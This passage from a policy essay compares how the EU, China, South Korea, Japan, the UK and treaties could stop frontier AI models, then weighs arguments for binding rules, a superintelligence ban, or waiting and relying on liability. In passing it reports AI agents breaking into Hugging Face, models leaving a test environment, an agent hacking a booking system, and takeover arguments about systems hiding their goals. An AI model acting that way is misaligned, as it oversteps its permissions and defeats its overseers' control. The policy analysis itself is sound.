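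Reporting has also been patchy. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on an earlier episode in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that it isn't clear how serious an incident must be. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch belongs to the panel of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, according to the European Commission.

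### Models that never leave the company

European law is less clear about a model that a company uses only for its own work than the Commission's "entire lifecycle" suggests.

The main clue to whether the EU AI Act covers models a company uses only internally is Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph that guides courts but does not bind them, and it gives no clear answer. It exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect anyone's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but then excludes models used before market release solely for research, development and prototyping.

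A model that automates a company's AI research fits both sentences, because a regulator would call it a systemic-risk model in daily use, while the company would call it a research model that nobody has sold. Apollo Research, a safety lab that has studied the question in detail, thinks the Act generally covers internal deployment but not the experimentation and training that come before it. It still finds the legal position of general-purpose models uncertain.

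Even if the AI Office won this argument, its remedies would fit poorly. Withdrawal and recall apply to products that customers already have. The office could require the company to reduce the risk, perhaps by running fewer copies of the model or cutting off their internet access, and could fine it for refusing. But its listed powers don't include ordering a company to stop training a model or to switch one off in a data center in Texas.

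### China

China's main rules for chatbots, the interim measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. This requirement is closer to licensing than anything in American or European law on frontier models.

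But officials mostly check for other dangers. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, business misconduct and people's privacy and rights. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

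The 2023 measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. China's AI rules therefore have roughly the same gap as Europe's, but the Chinese exemption is worded more clearly.

Chinese regulators have wide powers over data and national security, and companies seldom fight them in court. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove its app. An official who wanted an AI company to switch off an internal model would probably find a legal basis for the order or act without one. But the official would first have to know about the model, and the registration system gives regulators little information about models that companies use only internally.

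China's government now wants rules that apply earlier in an AI system's development. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could include training and internal use, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. But the State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then left it out in 2025, so this promise is weak evidence that one is close.

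A more surprising essay appeared that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay isn't binding, but it shows that the party lets its theorists treat loss of control as a real danger, which makes a Chinese rule on the subject more plausible than it was a few years ago.

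### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers AGI-level systems on paper. If a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets other criteria, its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law covers conduct abroad only if it affects Korean users or the Korean market, so it normally wouldn't apply to an American company's internal model.

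Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology. It asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice. It contains no penalties, and nothing in it would stop a developer that declined the advice from going ahead with an AGI-level system.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the best-known government teams for testing AI, but the country has no statute on frontier AI for it to enforce. Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models before release. If it found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could warn the company and ministers, but the company could still release the model. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but the government then delayed the bill.

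### International agreements

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Governments that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the treaty imposes no duties directly on developers. It largely exempts research and national security. It requires governments only to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights.

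The AI summit declarations and the United Nations resolutions on AI are not binding. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. No one can enforce this promise, although it would matter a great deal if someone could.

### Who could stop a model before its maker uses it?

| | Before use inside the company | Before release to the public |
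|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody clearly; an export letter could cut off foreign staff | The Commerce Department, on doubtful authority |
| European Union | Unclear; the AI Office might be able to demand precautions | The AI Office can restrict access to the EU market |
| China | No AI rule, but officials have broad general powers | The Cyberspace Administration, by refusing registration |
| South Korea | The science ministry, if the law covers the system | The science ministry, backed by a very small fine |
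| Japan | Nobody under the AI law | Nobody under the AI law |
| United Kingdom | Nobody under an AI law | Nobody under an AI law |

China's government is the only one in the table that could very likely stop a model before its maker uses it, and it would rely on the general power of the state to do so.

The effect of European rules depends as much on where developers are located as on how the rules are worded. Most leading developers train their models in the United States, so compliance with a European order would depend on how much a company wanted to keep its European customers. That is a strong incentive for a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, but it would be much weaker for one that believed its internal model was about to put it years ahead of everyone else.

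## The case for binding rules or a halt before the systems arrive

Many people who build frontier models now want governments to bind them by law before AGI-level systems arrive. A second group wants governments to forbid the most capable systems, permanently or until scientists agree on how to control them. Both groups fear irreversible harm, but they disagree about whether a regulator could ever have good grounds for approving such a system.

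### Four premises for binding rules

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that a model can have dangerous abilities its developer didn't expect, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that copies of a model spread fast. They wanted governments to set safety standards, consider licensing, and make developers report to a regulator.

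By late 2026 the case rested on roughly four premises:

1. Some of the harm would be permanent, or close to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that a more capable version of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July "could have caused catastrophic damage" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).
2. Governments need years to pass laws and build regulators, while AI changes in months. In Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, political institutions resemble Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to say hello.
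3. A company that slows down alone loses ground. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".
4. Evidence that would satisfy a skeptic may come too late, and waiting for it can "paradoxically make it harder to gather the information we need" (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

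If AGI-level systems cause permanent harm and the evidence comes late, rules have to be in place before the systems arrive, and lawmakers have to start now if legislation is slow. Developers' voluntary promises won't be enough, because competition gives companies a reason to break them.

### What the employees and Amodei ask for

The employees' statement, published on July 28, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Its signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the statement as a request to prepare, not a call to slow down now (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee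 Open Letter*).

Amodei went further on September 12 and called for a slower pace. The heads of the other large labs backed the idea within about nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarizes the proposal's five parts. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger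 new model to work on its successors, and a separate rule would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model on March 1. Under a 90-day wait, the model could not do AI research until May 30, though older models would continue that work. A loop in which each model builds a much better one could then repeat about four times a year at most. That is still very fast, so the wait would mainly rule out a runaway process that takes days or weeks.

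The power to block internal use is the larger change, because no American authority clearly has it today. But Amodei doesn't want a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

This group considers a country prepared if its government can see what the companies are doing and slow them down at short notice. That requires legal powers, testers and technical tools to be in place before they are needed. By that standard, the United States has barely started. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

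### Harm that nobody can undo

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could probably rebuild from that. An engineered pandemic, or AI systems that nobody can switch off, would fit the word "irreversible" better, but there is much less evidence about how likely those are.

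Delay does permanent harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay.

Supporters of early rules can answer that a catastrophe might prevent the cures that a delay would only postpone. This argument works well for a 90-day wait but much less well for a permanent ban, and it requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of AGI risk isn't meaningful because there are no past data to check the estimates against. Without a probability, the same reasoning would justify restricting any technology for which somebody can imagine a terrible outcome.

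A precaution that imposes little burden doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, though. Believing that the risk isn't tiny is enough, and the break-ins of 2026 make that fairly easy to believe. But no one has a good enough estimate to justify a burdensome precaution.

### Years for a law, months for a model

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and got its powers over frontier models in August 2026. During four of those years, according to Amodei, AI went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If a legislature starts drafting only after a system appears, its law could take effect several generations of models later.

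The AI Act also shows the risk of drafting rules early. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one during the legislative process. More generally, the definitions in current bills may not cover future models, according to a commentary in Lawfare. Amodei himself thinks the pause that some researchers proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time.

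One reply is that legislatures can begin with the parts of a regulatory system that take longest to set up and go out of date most slowly. They can create an agency, pay for testers and grant legal powers, while leaving the agency to revise the technical definitions. This is close to the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, who asked for a process that sets standards rather than one fixed standard.

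A skeptic could also point out that governments can act quickly when they want to. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline with a single letter. But a regulator that had planned for such a case could have made a narrower request with a stronger legal basis.

### Slowing down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Consider two companies that would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each can pull ahead by racing if its rival slows down, and has to race to keep up if its rival doesn't. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though neither wanted that outcome. A law that binds both would let them slow down together.

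Yet companies do sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on its successors. Amodei argues that the market rewards caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. If this effect is as strong as he thinks, the case for a law is weaker.

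Voluntary restraint appears to have limits. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everyone. A company would behave this way if it feared its rivals and would accept a long wait only if they had to accept it too, or if it thought a long wait mattered mostly for less careful developers. A voluntary system also can't do anything about a company that leaves it, and Stanton reports that Amodei thinks "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

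The companies could try to set a shared pace, but competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Countries face a similar dilemma, and fear of losing the lead to China is among the main objections to an American slowdown.

### How much evidence is enough?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may make useless or harmful rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that is already here.

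Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is also skewed, largely because companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some risks are also harder to measure than others, and a good safety record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before its crew died on the tenth.

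Casper and colleagues also think that calls for more evidence have a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

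The comparison with the tobacco industry is somewhat unfair. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence, while Lofgren's group was asking for evidence that nobody had. And if a lack of evidence is a reason to act, it is hard to say what finding would be a reason not to. Amodei accepts this point in a passage that Lawfare quotes, where he says the search for evidence must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

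Most of Casper and colleagues' recommendations hold up against the objection. They list 15 policy goals for gathering more evidence, and find that the United States, the EU, China and four other countries could all do much more to meet them. A duty to report incidents or let outsiders inspect a model produces evidence whether it points to danger or safety. This is a strong argument for disclosure but a much weaker one for a power to block models, which needs a further reason to think the danger is real.

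The incidents of 2026 are part of that reason. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls them "a warning shot to us all." AI agents have now attacked outsiders on their own, though a skeptic can still say that the attacks hurt nobody and did little damage. Supporters of early rules would answer that a government can only use a warning that comes before serious damage, and that such a warning will always look minor.

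### Do the companies want rules for their own benefit?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the plan would impose fixed costs, which a big lab with one family of models can absorb, but which would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

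Fixed costs do favor large companies. Suppose audits, tests and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

The usual remedy is a threshold. The heavier duties in the state laws begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's plan is for frontier companies, so a start-up that adapts a small model for dentists would have no duties under a sensibly written version. Sacks's point is stronger for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. A high threshold also carries a safety risk, because small models that anyone can download and modify may be dangerous too.

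The political scientist Dave Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Whether a slowdown would help the leader depends on how lawmakers design it. A cap on the abilities of the best model would let rivals catch up, while a cap on how fast each company may improve would preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic on top. Amodei's call to moderate the pace "across the industry" could mean either.

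Some of Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that injured people should be able to sue even a company that complied with every rule. But Hashim judged the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers would do better to judge Anthropic by the legislation it lobbies for, because an essay commits a company to very little.

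Karpf isn't against regulation either. He thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. So the self-interest charge is a good reason to have someone outside the industry write the rules, but it doesn't show that the premises are false. People with no AI company to protect, such as the state legislators, hold several of them too.

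### Why some people want a halt

VandeHei and Allen report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models entirely. The best-known public appeal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it.

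Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the fullest argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Combined with what Sanders says, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They train a system until it behaves well, and the goals inside may differ from the ones they wanted. Modern AI is "grown, not crafted", in the book's phrase.
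2. A system far more intelligent than people, with goals even somewhat different from theirs, would win a conflict with them.
3. There is no second try. Developers can practice only on systems too weak to take over, and whatever they learn must then work the first time on a system that could.
4. Developers can't control even the systems they have. Common Dreams quotes Sanders: company leaders admit they "do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control".

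It follows that nobody should build such a system until the science is much better.

This is also why safety standards don't satisfy the group. An inspector can approve a bridge because engineers understand why bridges fall. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has equivalent knowledge of superintelligent systems, and that one intending harm would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a regulator that approved it would be guessing. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to this view, calls even the standard Anthropic hopes other companies will copy "still woefully inadequate".

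Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI now concede part of the argument. In a memo published the same day as Amodei's second essay, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But they drew the milder conclusion that developers should accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

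The claim that there is no second try is the most disputed. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment goes wrong, and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If abilities grow in small steps, developers will see failures while they are still survivable and can learn from each one. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a fix for a weak system may stop working in a stronger one. The warnings in 2026 came before any catastrophe, as Amodei's view predicts, but they came from models that their developers believed they had contained, which gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares.

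Amodei's earlier objection to a pause also no longer holds. He thought a halt in 2023 would have left researchers with nothing useful to study, but by his own account the models of 2026 are useful to study. His remaining objections are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. Only the last contradicts the main argument for a halt, and he gives the least evidence for it.

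Supporters of a halt believe a country will be prepared for a superintelligent system only when scientists understand how to control it and the public has agreed to have it. In their view, new agencies and better-trained officials would not be enough, and until both conditions are met, the most a government can do is make sure that nobody builds one.

### What a ban would cover, and who could check

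Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

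The bill's definition is much broader than its title suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from sponsors Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That describes an AGI-level system, and arguably Astra. A court would have to decide how broad "a broad range" is, and a strict reading would outlaw products that people already use at work. The summary separately covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* also lists systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

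The vagueness matters because the penalties are severe. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.

Another weakness of any definition based on abilities is that a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to control computer chips, which inspectors can count in advance. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A draft treaty from their institute would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, and would probably have ruled out GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

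Verification would start with the supply chain. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could register the chips as they leave the factory and require owners to keep them in known data centers. Inspectors could then visit those data centers, as they do nuclear sites. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

Better software would gradually undermine the limit. If the computation needed to train a given system fell fourfold each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after five years what takes about 10²⁷ today. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. That would mean policing research as well as hardware, and a small group working in secret would be far harder to find than a data center.

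Sanders has a cruder measure that is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company is building a data center. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports the fear that Congress is "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes". But the moratorium would not limit what companies do in their existing data centers, which were enough to train every model that alarmed people in 2026.

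## The case for waiting until harms are known

Others argue that governments should let companies build and release AI systems, and pass narrow laws only after seeing which harms occur. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the investor David Sacks and the computer scientist Yann LeCun all defended versions of this view in 2026. The policy is reasonable for harms that a company can pay for. For larger harms, it works only if the country can recover from the first disaster, an assumption its supporters seldom state.

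### Five premises

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made the fullest case for waiting. According to R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that society thrives when innovators don't need approval before creating something. He calls the alternative, the precautionary principle, a "mother, may I" approach. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) called Europe's model "regulate-first" and America's "try-first".

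Combined with what LeCun, Sacks and Bessent say, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write good rules for a system whose design and uses are still unknown.
2. Early rules harden. They favor large companies, which can afford to comply, and legislatures rarely repeal them.
3. Benefits that never arrive are real losses, even though nobody can name the people who missed out.
4. Courts, liability law and existing agencies already deter much misconduct.
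5. The first serious harm will be small enough to survive and learn from.

If all five are true, waiting does little harm, and lawmakers who act later will write better laws because they will know what they are regulating.

### Never, not yet, and not from the states

Some opponents of AI rules say they want no AI-specific rules at all, but hardly anyone holds that position consistently. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) summarizes Thierer as wanting the government only to enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself. But Thierer's testimony also asked Congress to let CAISI and its parent agency oversee the safety of frontier models, and suggested giving them more authority and money. President Trump came closer to rejecting all AI-specific rules in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Pringle 2026,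 *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Yet he had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

Others object mainly to state laws. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York. He argued that state officials lack the expertise and classified intelligence to judge frontier models, and that one or two big states would set policy for everyone. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 takes a similar position. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) supports the framework as an alternative to "50 competing regimes", though he thinks it leaves important gaps.

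This is an argument for federal preemption. It supports waiting only if Congress overrides state laws and then passes none of its own.

The position that really competes with advance rules is "not yet", and the five premises matter most for that one.

### Rules for a machine nobody has seen

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and has since left Meta and founded his own company.

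A 1925 law on jet safety would have been useless, because nobody then could have known to test for the metal fatigue in pressurized cabins that destroyed two Comets, the first jet airliners, in 1954. But in 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the Commerce Department licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes. None of this required knowing about jets, and the system was in place when they arrived. LeCun could correctly reply that the act dealt with planes that were already crashing, but AI models are already breaking into other people's servers.

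Winter and Bullock, who are not arguing for inaction, give better support for the first premise. They expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier technologies, and they mention forecasts that underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade. The example also counts against waiting, because those forecasters expected too little change, and people who want to wait because they think AGI is far away are relying on a forecast too.

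Some things about future systems are also predictable. Mahmood (2026) wrote *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* for the America First Policy Institute, which favors deregulation. He thinks a small team of analysts could have predicted AI's rising demand for electricity years ahead, but the government had no such team. He concludes that the federal government is "not fully prepared for the AI revolution" and wants Congress to write CAISI into law and fund it better. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence should probably agree with him, since a government that can't test models must learn about their dangers from the companies or the news.

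### Who gains from early rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth billions to an established company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the company has much more reason to lobby than its customers do. The charge of regulatory capture rests on this theory. Thierer makes a version of the argument when he says that "paperwork favors the powerful", a line he borrows from Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government technology.

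Sacks applies this argument to Anthropic. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), whose title refers to the state office that licenses drivers, reports his claim that any AI agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Amodei answers that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food and labor rules.

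The restaurant comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it's a bit too simple. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, which costs far more than opening a restaurant. If licensing kept out even one serious newcomer, competition might weaken enough for customers to notice.

Leaving AI to the courts doesn't keep the industry from influencing the rules, because companies can also lobby to change liability law. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect them even if a model helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

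The people who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence. LeCun was working for Meta, which was promoting its own open models, when he accused other companies in 2023 of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Nearly everyone in this dispute stands to gain or lose money, so asking what a bill would do to newcomers is more useful than asking who proposed it.

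Sacks also fears that an industry body with voluntary AI safety standards would eventually make them compulsory, to the disadvantage of open models. In August he called proposed standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", referring to the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). Such a shift to compulsory standards is quite plausible, and some supporters of voluntary standards hope for it.

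The claim that governments rarely undo early rules has so far predicted AI policy poorly. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it, the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses, and Thierer himself notes that Colorado delayed its AI law. A federal statute would be harder to remove than an executive order, but Congress can include an expiry date.

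Waiting may also be bad for small companies. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) find mixed evidence that European technology rules have hurt innovation, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about future rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. A start-up deciding whether to train a large model in 2026 cannot know what Congress will require in 2028, so a clear and fairly light law might suit it better than no law.

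### Losses that nobody sees

The public blames regulators much more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. Victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can sue, but when people die because a good drug was delayed, their families usually never find out why. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, and officials at an AI agency would have the same reason.

A strong precautionary principle tells governments to act against anything that might cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids every option, including the precaution itself, because each might cause serious harm. A government afraid of nuclear accidents can refuse to build reactors, but it will probably burn more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear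 advice only because people focus on one risk and ignore the others.

Releasing an AI model might help somebody start a pandemic, and holding it back might delay a cure. Strictly applied, the precautionary principle rules out both, and it also rules out waiting to regulate, since that has risks too. Sunstein's argument is therefore a good reply to "better safe than sorry" but doesn't particularly support "wait and see". Lawmakers still have to compare the harms of acting with the harms of not acting.

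Sunstein also supports a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on them, provided that governments consider what the precautions cost. This exception fits AGI-level systems, and many people who want early rules for them ask for little more than that.

### How far lawsuits go

Bessent told a House committee in September that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that he and Sacks argue existing liability law would work better than new rules. A company that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and it knows its own models better than any official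 does. Courts also look at what happened, so nobody has to predict it. In keeping with this position, Bessent refuses to give the labs the "liability shield" he says they want from the government.

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after something goes wrong. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape a lawsuit. All of these considerations apply to frontier AI, and Shavell thought such cases called for both liability and regulation.

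American law probably gives AI companies a weaker incentive than Bessent suggests. Strict liability would make a company pay for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was, but Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)). Victims would then have to prove negligence by showing that a company's testing or safeguards were unreasonable, and nobody has yet settled what reasonable safeguards are. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

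A government safety standard would make these lawsuits easier to win, because a victim could point to the standard the company had ignored. Lawsuits and advance rules can help each other, though supporters of waiting often treat them as alternatives.

Several companies may also share the blame. In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. It is unclear whether that person should sue the user, the company that built the agent, or the developer of the underlying model. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility. She also thinks courts can sometimes infer fault without understanding a model's inner workings, as they could if a driverless car ran a red light. But courts have few precedents to follow.

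Finally, victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Eastland notes that the Force didn't specify the consequences. Liability doesn't work well without a duty to disclose every incident, which is a type of advance rule.

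### A $10 trillion harm

The hardest problem for liability is a harm larger than everything the company owns. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. A developer worth $1 trillion could not cover $10 trillion in damage if its model helped cause it. A pandemic could do that much damage. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

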